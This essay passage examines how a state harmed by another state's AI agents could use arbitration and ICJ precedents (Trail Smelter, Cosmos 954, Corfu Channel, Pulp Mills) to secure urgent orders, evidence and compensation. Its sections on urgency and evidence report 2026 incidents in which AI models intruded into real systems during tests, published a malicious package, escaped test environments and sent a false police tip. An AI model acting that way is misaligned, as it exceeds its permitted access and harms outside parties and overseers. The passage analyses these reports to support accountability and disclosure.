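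This part of the award would interest B's negotiators most, because it amounts to an international licence for one private plant, with monitoring and a way to update the rules. A similar award for AI agents might limit what they can reach on foreign networks, require a log that both states can read, and let technical experts revise the limits as systems change.

The award's weak point is its treatment of further damage by the smelter. Canada had to pay for such damage even if the smelter had followed every rule, but "only when and if" the two governments agreed on how to handle the claims. Payment of up to US$7,500 a year for American inspections depended on the same agreement. The convention had left later claims to the governments, and the arbitrators did not go beyond it. If copies of A's agents were still running after an award, B would want the same tribunal to keep the power to decide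 on any further outage.

### Testing the conditions against an AI accident

Canada had promised before the hearings to pay whatever the arbitrators decided it owed. It argued that the fumes had done no damage after 1 January 1932, but the United States never had to prove that Canadian officials had been careless. If A agreed to the same terms after the outage, it would give up its best defence, because if it had promised only due diligence, the main dispute would be whether its regulators had been negligent. Other states and the company's customers would also cite the concession against it. A would give up much less if the assurance already obliged it to compensate B however careful it had been. Under the special agreement, the arbitrators would then only have to decide whether the agents came from A and how much B lost.

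The harm at Trail was also easy to locate. One plant sent one gas down one valley every year, so scientists could study the next growing season if the last one left doubts. The arbitrators still had trouble assessing damage to the forests. They complained that neither government had surveyed the timber as it stood on 1 January 1932, the date from which damage counted, so they had to work from older surveys and allow for fires and insects.

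B's outage lasted nine days and may never happen again. The logs are on computers in A, and the company may have replaced the model since. If the logs survive, they could be far more precise than tree rings, and investigators might even be able to rerun the agents in a test environment. B's own task is to keep good records of how its hospitals and payment systems perform in ordinary weeks, since the two governments at Trail neglected to keep baseline records. Lost output, which makes up 450 million of B's 600 million claim, is a weak part of it in any case, because the Trail arbitrators refused compensation for lost business.

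Finally, the two countries had similar interests. The arbitrators noted that an American company might one day injure Canadian interests, so each government wanted rules it could accept as either claimant or defendant. Neither wanted to ruin industry for the sake of farmers, or the reverse. A and B do not have similar interests in this sense, because B has given up frontier AI and will almost never be the defendant. Two host states, such as the United States and China, could.

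A has made the same promise to many forgoing states, and the next one to bring a claim will start negotiating from whatever A pays B. A therefore has a reason to fight B's claim even if it could easily afford to pay.

### The pandemic as a test of the precedent

The legal scholar Alfred Rubin thought the great precedent in the Trail case was the two governments' agreement on Canadian liability, not the tribunal's decision. The arbitrators did say that Canada had a duty apart from the convention, so the case is some authority for a general rule. But Canada had not questioned the principle, so the arbitrators heard no argument against it and did not really test it.

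This mattered in 2020, when lawyers tried to use the case against China. In a Just Security post that March, Russell Miller and William Starshak relied on the arbitrators' decision to hold Canada liable, and argued that the seriousness of the pandemic was hardly in doubt. Their account leaves out that Canada had already agreed to pay. Miller's longer article, *Pandemic as Transboundary Harm*, argues more cautiously that the rule reaches beyond pollution and would cover the pandemic if regulatory failure in China caused it. The article leaves the facts to the states involved, perhaps through a process like the one used for Trail. But that process began when Canada signed a convention, and China has not signed a similar agreement.

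There were also legal objections. Young (2021), in *State Responsibility for COVID-19*, concludes that the spread of a disease between countries is not transboundary harm, and that treating it as such would endanger the position of individuals in international law. That worry seems specific to illnesses that people carry, so B could answer that it does not apply to software agents. Just Security's *Trail Smelter Arbitration Offers Little Guidance for COVID-19 Suits against China* responds to a June 2020 US Senate hearing on letting Americans sue China in US courts. It argues that an arbitration between two governments is no precedent for such private claims.

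Governments themselves mostly did not get involved. David Fidler observed on Just Security in 2020 that states had shown little interest in applying the law of state responsibility to disease. B would be in a better position than the pandemic's victims because the assurance specifies what A owed. But A, like China, would not be obliged to arbitrate.

### Gut Dam

In the Gut Dam case, Canada promised to pay for any damage half a century before the damage occurred. Canada wanted a dam across a channel of the St. Lawrence River, between a Canadian island and an American one, to improve navigation. The US Congress consented in 1902, and one condition was that Canada would pay for any damage the dam caused. According to the National Archives' *Lake Ontario Claims Tribunal*, no substantial claims followed until 1951 and 1952, when storms and floods damaged property on the southern shore of Lake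 Ontario.

The owners complained to Congress and sued Canada in American courts. Canada put off negotiations while the suits were pending, and the courts then dismissed them for lack of jurisdiction. In August 1962 Congress told an American claims commission to start collecting the owners' claims. The commission would hand over the files if the two governments agreed to arbitrate. They signed an agreement in March 1965, and the tribunal came into being in October 1966, more than fourteen years after the storms.

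The tribunal sent both governments about twenty questions and held a few hearings on causation and liability. It decided that the dam had caused only part of the damage. The governments then negotiated the sum themselves, and Canada paid US$350,000.

So B cannot assume that even a friendly neighbour will soon keep a promise to pay if no tribunal is ready to decide the amount. But the Gut Dam arbitrators did not have to calculate every owner's loss. Once they had ruled on causation, the two governments could settle the rest. That could suit A and B too, since they will probably find it hardest to agree on the origin of the outage.

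### Cosmos 954 and the Space Liability Convention

On 24 January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. Some of the fragments were radioactive enough to kill. Canada asked the Soviet ambassador about the reactor the same day, and the Soviet Union gave its first substantial written answers in March and May. The search and cleanup lasted until October.

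Canada and the Soviet Union were both parties to the 1972 Space Liability Convention, which makes the launching state absolutely liable for damage that its space object does on the ground, so Canada did not have to show that Soviet engineers had been careless. This is the closest rule in force to the promise of compensation that B would like from A.

Under the convention, a claim goes through diplomatic channels first. If the states have not settled within a year after the claimant gives notice that it has submitted its documents, either can demand a claims commission. Each state appoints one member, and they choose a chairman together. If they cannot agree on a chairman within four months, either can ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint one. If a state refuses to appoint its own member, the other can have the chairman decide alone. The commission rules on the claim and the amount, normally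 within a year, and must publish its decision.

A launching state therefore cannot stop the commission from sitting, but under Article XIX the award is binding only if the parties have agreed that it should be. Otherwise it is a recommendation that they must consider in good faith. During the negotiations the Soviet Union and its allies would not accept compulsory decisions by outsiders, and the states that wanted binding awards accepted this compromise rather than have no convention. When the UN General Assembly approved the text in 1971, it noted that a state could declare on joining that it would treat awards as binding in disputes with any state that had done the same.

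Canada settled its claim without convening a commission. Its search had cost nearly C$14 million, but it claimed only C$6,041,174.70. According to *After the Fall*, the claim covered only the additional cost of the search, not what Canada would have spent on staff and equipment anyway, and Canada did not ask for interest. Talks began about a year after the claim and took three sessions in 1980. The Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, without expressly admitting liability. *Canada settles with Russia for satellite crash* (Cohen, 1981) reported this as less than half the original claim.

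The protocol that Canada and the Soviet Union signed on 2 April 1981 settles "all matters connected with the disintegration" (Government of Canada, 1981). Canada's statement of claim, reprinted in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), had reserved the right to claim for damage it had not yet discovered, but Canada gave up that right by signing the protocol. B should be careful about copying this wording, because A's agents might have left something in a hospital network that nobody finds for two years. B could exclude from the settlement any damage that neither side could reasonably have known about when it signed.

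Canada had a strong claim over Cosmos 954 because liability was absolute, the debris had Cyrillic lettering on it, and the Soviet Union admitted the satellite was its own. Even so, Canada recovered about a fifth of what it had spent.

### Why a host state would consent

A has a reason to bargain with B until B gives up frontier AI. By the time the outage is over, A already has what it bargained for, and B wants US$600 million from it. A has no legal need to agree to a tribunal that might order it to pay.

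Suppose A's lawyers think that B has an even chance of winning, and that a tribunal would award only the 150 million for repairs and emergency care. Arbitration would then cost A about 75 million on average, plus fees. If B can already sue under a jurisdiction clause, A has a reason to settle for about that much. If B has nowhere to sue, A weighs paying 75 million only against the diplomatic and commercial consequences of refusing, and may offer 10 million out of goodwill. A jurisdiction clause can therefore greatly increase what B receives, even if B never sues.

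B's best offer is probably finality. B could release A and the developer from every other claim over the outage and accept payment without an admission, as Canada did. It could also limit the arbitrators to deciding causation and the amount of compensation, so that nobody examines A's regulators in public. This would be a real concession, because C and the other forgoing states may want to know about the regulators' failures more than anything else.

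B could also let the arbitrators reduce the award for its own mistakes, such as leaving hospitals without working backups. Miller sees this kind of adjustment in the Trail remedy and recommends it for the pandemic. Finally, B could let the developer keep operating in B under agreed limits, much as the Trail award let the smelter keep operating under limits. A company that wants to keep its customers might press its own government to sign.

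Threatening A with lawsuits is harder. If B's citizens sue A in B's courts, they run into state immunity, which protects one state from the courts of another. FPRI's *Pursuing Politics Through Legal Means* (2020) explains that American law makes an exception for commercial activities, but that the pandemic claims against China were mostly about regulation, which the exception does not cover. Missouri won a default judgment of about US$24 billion against China in 2025, but that was for hoarding protective equipment, which the courts treated as commercial. A claim that A failed to supervise its developers would be about regulation, like most of the pandemic claims.

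A private developer normally has no such immunity, so suing the company is a much stronger threat than suing A if the company has customers or assets in B. A might then settle to end the lawsuits. B would have to time the lawsuits carefully, because those over Gut Dam gave Canada a reason to wait.

B could also ban the company's products, but its banks may depend on them. It could threaten to leave the treaty and build frontier AI. A would take that threat seriously in the first few years, but less so as B's expertise disappears. The threat would be more serious if many forgoing states made it together, because A would lose the restraint it wanted from all of them.

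The Washington farmers tried something like this when they agreed not to settle individually. The company's separate payments stopped, and Canada did not pay the US$350,000 until more than seven years later. A state that forgoes a separate settlement while its hospitals are closed may not be able to wait that long.

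## Urgent orders and evidence

The farmers near the Trail smelter waited years while two governments negotiated, but State B's hospitals are offline and it needs someone to order A to stop the agents now. International courts can issue provisional measures, which are urgent, binding orders that protect the parties' rights until judgment. These take weeks, so B would probably get its order after the nine-day outage had ended. The order could still stop A and its company from deleting the records that B needs to prove its case.

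### The conditions for provisional measures

Article 41 of the ICJ's Statute lets the Court order measures to preserve either side's rights when circumstances require them. A 2025 Verfassungsblog article lists the five conditions for such measures, which the Court has assessed together since *Belgium v. Senegal*.

The Court can order urgent measures only if it appears to have jurisdiction ("prima facie" jurisdiction). It need not be certain at this stage, but the judges have examined the question more closely since Georgia's case against Russia in 2008. Sudan's request against the United Arab Emirates failed on this requirement.

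The rights that B claims must also be plausible. The Court at first asked only whether such a right might exist in law, but it now tends to ask also whether the other state's conduct might have breached it. B therefore needs some evidence when it files. If A promised a result, B can point to traffic from A's servers. If A promised only due diligence, B must also point to something that A's regulators failed to do, and B is unlikely to learn of such a failure within days.

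The measures B requests must be linked to those rights. B can ask A to suspend the agents that reached B's hospitals, but not to close an unrelated laboratory.

The last two conditions are a risk of irreparable harm, and urgency, which means that the harm could happen before the final judgment. Danger to life or health easily counts as irreparable. In its 2018 order against the United States, the Court protected certain imports into Iran for that reason. B's 450 million in lost output would not count, because A could compensate B for it later.

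Urgency is harder to show once B's hospitals have recovered, because B would have to persuade the judges that the agents might attack again. In 2006 the Court refused Argentina's request to stop Uruguay from building pulp mills on their shared river, partly because the mills were not yet operating and posed no imminent threat.

A could also defeat the request by promising the Court that the agents will stay switched off. In 2009 the Court refused Belgium an order against Senegal because Senegal had formally assured it that Habré would not leave the country. A developer might make the promise unnecessary by acting first. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* reports that in October 2026 the American company Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations after its Claude models had misbehaved on real websites.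 B should answer that a company can reverse a voluntary step at any time. It could cite the Iranian case, where the Court found American assurances about humanitarian trade inadequate.

It is hard to predict how strictly the Court will apply the conditions. In an opinion attached to an ICJ order (2024), one judge agreed that a claimant must meet all of them, but denied that the Court may always reject a request after finding just one unmet. *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* points to three recent refusals in which the Court discussed only a few of the conditions. B's lawyers should therefore prepare evidence on all five.

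Lawyers disagreed for decades about whether these orders were binding. The Court settled the matter in 2001 in *LaGrand*, which Germany brought over two German brothers whom Arizona had sentenced to death. It held that provisional measures create legal obligations. Breaking one is therefore a separate wrong, which a claimant can prove even if most of its other claims fail. In 2024 the Court found that Russia had broken an interim order, though it rejected most of Ukraine's claims.

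### How long an order takes

| Case | Request | Order | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LaGrand* (Germany v. United States) | 2 March 1999 | 3 March 1999 | 1 |
| Ukraine v. Russia, Genocide Convention | 26 February 2022 | 16 March 2022 | 18 |
| South Africa v. Israel | 29 December 2023 | 26 January 2024 | 28 |
| Qatar v. United Arab Emirates | 11 June 2018 | 23 July 2018 | 42 |
| Argentina v. Uruguay (refused) | 4 May 2006 | 13 July 2006 | 70 |
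| The Gambia v. Myanmar | 11 November 2019 | 23 January 2020 | 73 |

The Court gives requests for urgent orders priority over its other work, but it normally holds a hearing, and both states need time to prepare. In *LaGrand*, it skipped the hearing and acted within a day because Arizona was about to execute the second brother. B could ask for the same treatment if patients were dying. While a request is pending, the Court's President can send the other state a letter asking, but not ordering, it to act so that any later order can still have an effect. The President wrote to Russia three days after Ukraine filed in 2022.

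AI accidents can happen much faster than courts issue urgent orders. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a Claude model that published a malicious software package on a public registry during a test. In the hour or so that the package was online, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. No court could have intervened in that time. Even Ukraine's 18-day wait for an order was twice as long as B's outage.

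A full case takes far longer. The ICJ gave its main judgment in *Corfu Channel* almost two years after the United Kingdom filed. *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010) took almost four years, from 4 May 2006 to 20 April 2010, and The Gambia waited seven years for its judgment against Myanmar. By then A's company would have replaced its model several times, and the engineers who had run the agents might have left.

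B should therefore use its request mainly to secure evidence. In January 2020 the Court ordered Myanmar to prevent the destruction of evidence related to The Gambia's allegations. A similar order against A could cover the agents' logs and the version of the model that was running. The order would still bind A if the outage had ended, and A would find it awkward to argue that it needed the freedom to delete that evidence.

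### Acting before the arbitrators exist

If the assurance sends disputes to arbitration, B has an extra problem, because there may be no arbitrators yet and the states can take months to appoint them. Under Article 290(5) of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a state can ask for provisional measures from any court both sides accept while the arbitral tribunal is being formed. If they have not agreed on a court within two weeks of the request, the claimant can go to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) in Hamburg. As the legal scholar Nigel Bankes explains, ITLOS can then act in a dispute it will not itself decide. It checks whether the future arbitrators would appear to have jurisdiction and whether the situation is urgent. The arbitrators can later change or cancel its order.

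The Netherlands used this procedure after Russia seized the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Dutch-flagged Greenpeace ship, and detained the people on board. According to ITLOS's *The "Arctic Sunrise" Case (Kingdom of the Netherlands v. Russian Federation)*, the Netherlands began arbitration on 4 October 2013, waited the required two weeks and applied to ITLOS on 21 October. Russia refused to take part, but ITLOS held a hearing and on 22 November ordered Russia to release the ship and the people once the Netherlands had posted a bond. This was 32 days after the request and 49 days after the arbitration began.

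In the other well-known case, Ukraine asked ITLOS on 16 April 2019 to order the release of three naval vessels and 24 servicemen held by Russia. The tribunal ordered their release on 25 May, 39 days later (ITLOS, 2019).

If an accident assurance copied Article 290(5), B would lose the first two weeks, longer than its whole outage, waiting for A to agree on a court, which A has no reason to do. The drafters should name the standing court or emergency arbitrator in the assurance and let B apply on the day of the accident. They should also set a deadline for the order, such as 72 hours, and let the judge rule without A if A does not respond. Before they sign, the states should confirm that the named court has agreed to do this work.

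### Burden and standard of proof

A state that asserts a fact normally has to prove it. In *Case Concerning Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), Argentina claimed that waste from the Orion mill in Uruguay was polluting the river. It argued that the river treaty's precautionary approach reversed the burden of proof, or at least placed it equally on both states. Uruguay replied that no provision of the treaty said so, and the Court agreed, but it added that a defendant should cooperate by providing relevant evidence in its possession.

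Argentina then lost the pollution claim because the Court found "no conclusive evidence" that Uruguay had failed to act with due diligence (Cariboni, 2010, *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River*). But it won on procedure, because Uruguay had authorised the mills without first informing the two countries' joint river commission. B's case could easily divide in the same way. To prove that A's regulators were careless, B needs technical evidence about what they could have done, but the dates of the accident and the report are enough to prove that A broke a separate duty to report accidents within three days.

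The ICJ has no single standard of proof, but it expects more convincing evidence for graver accusations. In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the United Kingdom accused Albania of conspiring with Yugoslavia to lay the mines. A former Yugoslav naval officer, Karel Kovacic, testified that he had seen mines loaded onto two Yugoslav ships shortly before the explosions. The court said that a charge of "such exceptional gravity" called for more certainty than his testimony provided. In 2007 it required "fully conclusive" evidence that Serbia had committed genocide in Bosnia.

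A claim that A supervised its companies badly is much less grave. Judge Christopher Greenwood addressed this point in his separate opinion in *Pulp Mills* (ICJ 2010). He agreed that Argentina had not proved its pollution claim, but thought Argentina should have had to show only that its account was more likely than not, because a higher standard would make environmental claims almost impossible to win. The majority did not expressly adopt this view, so B should ask for the words "more likely than not" in the assurance.

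### Inferences from Corfu Channel

The United Kingdom argued in the alternative that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever had laid them. The Court held that Albania's control of its waters neither proved that it knew nor shifted the burden of proof. But a state harmed from inside another's territory often cannot obtain direct proof, so the Court allowed it "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

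The judges relied partly on Albania's behaviour. It watched the channel closely and had fired towards British cruisers in May 1946. After British minesweepers found the minefield that November, Albania complained to the UN about the ships but not the mines, and it opened no investigation.

The rest of the evidence was physical. The Court's experts, three naval officers from Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, calculated that laying the mines would have taken at least two hours. Two of them then went to the Albanian coast and, on a moonless night, had a blacked-out motor ship sail past a lookout post at a monastery. They heard the engine at 1,800 metres and sighted the ship at 570. The nearest mine lay 500 metres from the shore. The Court concluded that Albania must have known about the minelaying, and held it responsible by eleven votes to five. In *Dissenting opinion by Judge Krylov*, the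 Soviet judge doubted that indirect evidence could ever establish a state's responsibility.

B can rely on *Corfu Channel* because A controls access to the data centres. But AI agents can't be watched from the shore as the channel could, and A's regulators may not have known what was happening, since even developers have overlooked intrusions by their own models for months. Albania's close watch over the channel also helped to establish its responsibility, so a host state that regularly inspects its AI companies may be easier to hold responsible than one that never does. The assurance can correct this by requiring A to monitor the companies, so that A's ignorance becomes evidence against it.

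### Technical experts

The ICJ can appoint its own experts under Article 50 of its Statute but seldom does. Yusuf (2018), in *Le recours à des experts désignés par la Cour*, a speech he gave as the Court's President, counted four occasions: two in *Corfu Channel*, one in the Gulf of Maine case and one in a coastal boundary case between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. The Court appointed experts again in 2020 to help value the damage Uganda had done in the Congo.

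The ICJ appointed no experts in *Pulp Mills*, and several judges criticised it for that. In a joint dissent (ICJ, 2010), Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma wrote that the Court could not adequately weigh complex scientific evidence on its own. They gave the example of choosing between two- and three-dimensional models of a river's flow. Judge Yusuf wrote in a declaration that the Court should have sought expert help on the mill's effects.

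The states had listed some of their own scientists as counsel, so the other side could not cross-examine them. The Court objected in its judgment. It now writes to the parties before hearings to ask them to call such people as witnesses, and Yusuf thinks the old practice has ended.

Yusuf also answered a complaint that the judges quietly consult "ghost experts" whose advice the parties never see. He said these people are temporary staff who explain technical matters to judges and write no reports. This only partly answers the complaint, because B and A still could not correct a mistake in an explanation they had never heard.

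In B's case, the equivalent of the night test would be to run the same agents again in a copy of the hospital network. The experts would need the original model, and they would need many runs because an AI model can behave differently each time. Albania let the Court's experts in, and its officials attended the tests. Without A's cooperation, experts would have only B's part of the record. B has few specialists of its own, so a clause requiring the tribunal to appoint independent experts would help B more than A.

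### Secrecy

A may say that the records are secret, especially if the developer also works for its armed forces. In *Corfu Channel* the Court asked the United Kingdom for the naval orders its ships had carried. The British refused, citing naval secrecy, and their witnesses would not answer questions about the orders. The Court inferred nothing from the refusal beyond what the events suggested. In the Bosnian genocide case, it declined Bosnia's request to demand uncensored copies of Serbian defence documents. Article 49 of the Statute lets the Court call for documents and formally note a refusal, but the Court has no power to search a government's files.

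Other tribunals have found ways to see such material. In 1997 the appeal judges of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that Croatia could not withhold documents just by invoking national security. They allowed private hearings, redacted copies and examination by a single judge. An arbitral panel lacks the powers that the UN Security Council gave that tribunal, but A and B could agree to use the same methods.

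B cannot simply take the records. In the Corfu Channel case, the Royal Navy swept the mines from Albanian waters against Albania's wishes three weeks after the explosions. Britain argued that it had to secure the evidence before somebody removed it. The International Court of Justice held that the operation violated Albania's sovereignty, and warned that only powerful states could use a right to do this. If B's intelligence service broke into the developer's servers to copy the logs, A could bring its own claim.

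### How late a victim may learn of an incident

On 18 July 2026 a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told it to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the company discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The site had marked the tip as spam. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them, but then found it in the site's records.

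The company disclosed the case on 9 October, along with others, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It said that the impact was minimal and that it had briefed the White House and notified every government agency involved. It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their own request. The impact seems to have been tiny, but an affected government would have had just as little warning of a serious incident that left no obvious damage. Philadelphia could check the company's account because it still had the record, but a hospital that deletes its network logs after 60 days would have had nothing to check it against.

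Anthropic's earlier disclosures show how much the evidence of intrusions depends on the developer's search. The company began reviewing its cybersecurity tests in July, only after OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found intrusions into the systems of three organisations, the earliest from April. The two organisations it managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) then reported a fourth intrusion, from January, which the first search had missed. The company widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, the records of what its models wrote and did. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review.

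If B had asked A in July about the January intrusion, A could have passed on the developer's honest but mistaken answer that it had found only three intrusions. B should therefore also ask how the developer searched, and should want outsiders to repeat the search. Anthropic arranged a review of this kind with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, but did so voluntarily.

B would hold only the first of these records itself:

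| Record | Who holds it | What B could prove with it |
|---|---|---|
| Network logs, and performance records from ordinary weeks | B's hospitals and banks | When the outage began and what it disrupted |
| Transcripts of the agents' actions, with their instructions | The developer, or a contractor that ran the agents | That the agents caused the outage, and what their operators had told them to do |
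| The exact model version, with its tools and permissions | The developer | Whether the same agents do the same thing in a test |
| Safety tests and internal incident reports | The developer | Whether the company knew of the fault |
| Licences, inspection reports and letters from the company | A's regulators | What A knew, when it knew it, and what it neglected |

In the July incidents, the transcripts showed that Anthropic had told its models they had no internet access when they did. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner. An investigator who saw only the intrusions could not have known about this mistake, but a careful regulator might have caught it. To hold A responsible for a lack of due diligence, B would still need the regulators' own files in the last row.

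### A duty to preserve and disclose

Without a special duty, B can ask for these records, and the tribunal may draw cautious inferences if A refuses. The assurance could go much further:

> If a Party notifies another that an AI system run in the other's territory may have harmed it, the notified Party shall within 24 hours order all holders of relevant records to preserve them, and within ten days give the tribunal's experts access to them. The records include transcripts, instructions, the model version, safety tests and the regulators' files. If the notified Party fails to do so, the tribunal shall presume that the system caused the harm and that the notified Party failed to supervise it, unless that Party proves otherwise.

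The last sentence shifts the burden of proof by treaty, which Argentina failed to persuade the court to do in *Pulp Mills*. State A could no longer gain by letting a company delete its logs. If A has promised due diligence, the shift in burden might decide the case.

A would reasonably object that the model is probably its company's most valuable secret, and that a copy in foreign hands could help someone build frontier AI, which the treaty exists to limit. The clause therefore gives access not to B but to the tribunal's experts, who could run their tests on the company's premises. A would also reasonably fear that vague complaints would force its companies to store everything, so the parties could require B to identify the affected systems and the dates.

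Under the clause, the duty starts only when B sends a notice, and B may not know that anything has happened. The assurance should therefore also set a minimum storage period for all agent transcripts, whether or not B has complained. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January intrusion, so six months would have been too short, and two years would be safer. B should require its hospitals and banks to keep their network logs for just as long.

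## What a tribunal can order and award

If B finds a court with jurisdiction, obtains the records and proves that A's regulators broke the assurance, the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility give it five kinds of remedy. The first two in the table deal with the breach, and the other three repair the harm it caused.

| Remedy | When A owes it | What B could ask for |
|---|---|---|
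| Cessation | The breach is still going on | A suspends the agents until it has tested them, or revokes a licence it should not have granted |
| Guarantees of non-repetition | The circumstances call for them | A changes its testing rules and opens new models to foreign inspectors |
| Restitution | It is possible, and the burden is not out of all proportion to the benefit | A has the developer remove its agents from B's networks and return any copied data |
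| Compensation | Damage remains that money can measure | A pays for repairs, emergency care and proven lost profits |
| Satisfaction | Injury remains that the other remedies cannot repair | A admits the breach, apologises, or investigates the officials responsible |

State A must stop its breach and give guarantees of non-repetition even if nobody has shown any harm, according to a law firm's Mondaq summary of the climate opinion.

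Withdrawing a model can be difficult. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can copy and run it, and A cannot recall the copies. B's banks may also depend on the same model, so a complete withdrawal could cause a second outage. B would probably do better to ask A to keep the agents away from hospital and payment networks until the agents pass a test.

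### Whether a court would order a host state to stop a developer

The company is not a party to a case between states, so a court could only order A to use its powers over the company. Two earlier cases suggest when a court would make such an order.

In *Pulp Mills*, Argentina wanted Uruguay to dismantle the Orion mill. The International Court of Justice refused because Uruguay had breached only its duties to inform and consult Argentina, and the Court considered its finding of a breach sufficient satisfaction. It also refused to order guarantees of non-repetition, since it normally assumes that a state will not repeat conduct the Court has declared wrongful. If B proves only that A reported the outage late, B should expect a similar result.

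Australia did better against Japan in 2014, when the Court found that Japan's Antarctic whaling programme did not meet the whaling treaty's exception for scientific research. The Court ordered Japan to revoke the permits and grant no more for that programme, but Japan began a redesigned programme the following year. A developer could similarly replace a withdrawn model with a near copy, so B should ask for an order that covers successors with the same fault.

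The climate opinion supports orders of this kind. According to a chapter on remedies in Tigre, Bönnemann and De Spiegeleir's *The ICJ's Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2025), the Court said that cessation may require a state to repeal laws or permits that enable the breach.

A court is most likely to stop a developer if the licence itself breaks the treaty. For example, if the assurance forbids A to license any agent that has not passed specified tests, the order would follow directly from the breach. If A has promised only reasonable supervision, it can comply in many ways, and judges would normally leave the choice to A.

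A might object, with reason, that stopping the company would expose A to claims by foreign shareholders. *Reparations, Climate Change, and the Background Rules of International Law* (2025) describes how tribunals under investment treaties have awarded investors very large sums against states, including for environmental regulation. A can reduce this risk by making every licence subject to suspension from the start.

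### Linking the breach to the loss

B can recover money only for losses that the breach caused. The International Court of Justice requires a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the loss. In *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2022), the Democratic Republic of the Congo argued that an unbroken chain of events from Uganda's invasion to the damage was enough. The Court disagreed, because some losses are too remote even if they would not have happened without the breach.

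If A promised only due diligence, B must also show that proper supervision would have stopped the agents, and failure to show this could defeat its whole claim for money. In 2007 the Court held that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. It awarded no compensation, because Bosnia had not shown that Serbia would have averted the massacre by doing its duty.

Uganda relied on that judgment, but the Court distinguished it for Ituri, a Congolese district that Uganda had occupied. As the occupying power, Uganda had a duty to restrain other armed groups there. It therefore owed reparation for a particular injury there unless it proved that the injury did not result from its own failure. Outside Ituri, Congo generally had the burden of proof.

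B could argue that A controls its own territory at least as firmly as Uganda controlled Ituri. A would reply that the Ituri rule belongs to the law of occupation, and a tribunal might well agree. Writing the rule into the assurance would be safer, because A would then have to compensate B unless A proved that the accident would have happened even with full compliance.

The Court kept the same test of causation in the climate opinion. It accepted that causation is harder to establish for climate change than for local pollution, but it did not accept that this makes responsibility impossible. Tigre and colleagues note that the Court did not specify how to apply the test. B can therefore cite the opinion against an argument that AI systems are too complex for anyone to trace the cause of a harm, but B still has to show what caused its own harm.

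### When several states contributed

Suppose the agents entered B's hospitals through software that another state, D, had promised to inspect, and that B had ignored a security update. A would argue that it should pay for only a fraction of the harm.

In *Corfu Channel*, Albania had to pay for all the damage to the British ships although it had not laid the mines. The Court cited that case in 2022 to show that one state may owe full reparation for harm with several causes. It added that in other situations responsibility should be divided, and gave no general rule for choosing between the two. In the 2022 case, Congo had asked Uganda to pay for 45 per cent of all the war damage because roughly that share of Congolese territory was under Ugandan influence. The Court found no basis for this figure in law or fact, but said that other causes did not free Uganda from paying.

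On climate change, the Court said that scientists can trace each state's contribution to emissions and that a claimant can invoke each state's responsibility separately. It did not say how to divide compensation among the responsible states. B's case is simpler in one respect, since it is likely to involve only two or three states.

The assurance could make A liable for the whole loss and leave A to recover D's share. The Space Liability Convention already does this for states that launch a satellite together. Under the Commission's articles, A could still ask for a reduction for B's own negligence, such as the missed update.

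### Two awards and how the Court reached them

Two judgments show how the Court sets compensation for harm. The sums in the table are in millions of US dollars and exclude interest.

| Case and type of loss | Claimed | Awarded |
|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica: damage to a wetland | 2.88 | 0.12 |
| Costa Rica: monitoring during Nicaragua's presence | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Costa Rica: later monitoring and police posts | 3.55 | 0.03 |
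| Costa Rica: a dyke to protect the wetland | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| **Costa Rica: total** | **6.71** | **0.36** |
| Congo: deaths, injuries and other harm to people | 4,350 | 225 |
| Congo: property | 240 | 40 |
| Congo: natural resources | 1,044 | 60 |
| Congo: damage to the economy as a whole | 5,714 | 0 |
| **Congo: total** | **11,348** | **325** |

In *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2018), the International Court of Justice awarded compensation for environmental damage for the first time. Nicaragua had dug channels through a wetland on its border with Costa Rica, clearing 6.19 hectares and felling nearly 300 trees. Costa Rica estimated the value of what the wetland provides over fifty years, such as timber, wildlife habitat and carbon storage, partly from studies of places like Mexico and Thailand. Nicaragua proposed US$309 per hectare per year, the amount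 Costa Rica pays landowners to protect habitat.

The Court accepted neither figure and valued the damage to the wetland as a whole. It started from Nicaragua's alternative estimate of US$84,296, explained why this was too low, and awarded US$120,000 without showing how it calculated the increase. It added US$2,708.39 for restoration.

The Court was much more exact about expenses. It corrected a flight that Costa Rica had recorded as 11.6 hours when the log showed 4.6. It allowed the cost of satellite images only up to 30 square kilometres each, because most covered far more than the disputed area. It refused to compensate Costa Rica for the regular salaries of officials, whom it would have paid anyway, or for more than US$3 million spent on staffing police posts, whose purpose was general border security. It allowed almost the entire cost of the dyke, including spare materials, because the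 site was hard to reach and it was reasonable to order extra. With interest of US$20,150, the total award came to US$378,890.59. ESCR-Net reports that Nicaragua paid it in full the next month.

Congo's claim arose from Uganda's invasion and occupation of parts of the country between 1998 and 2003. The Court had found Uganda responsible in 2005 and left the two states to negotiate the amount of reparations, but they failed to agree. By the 2022 judgment, much of the evidence had disappeared.

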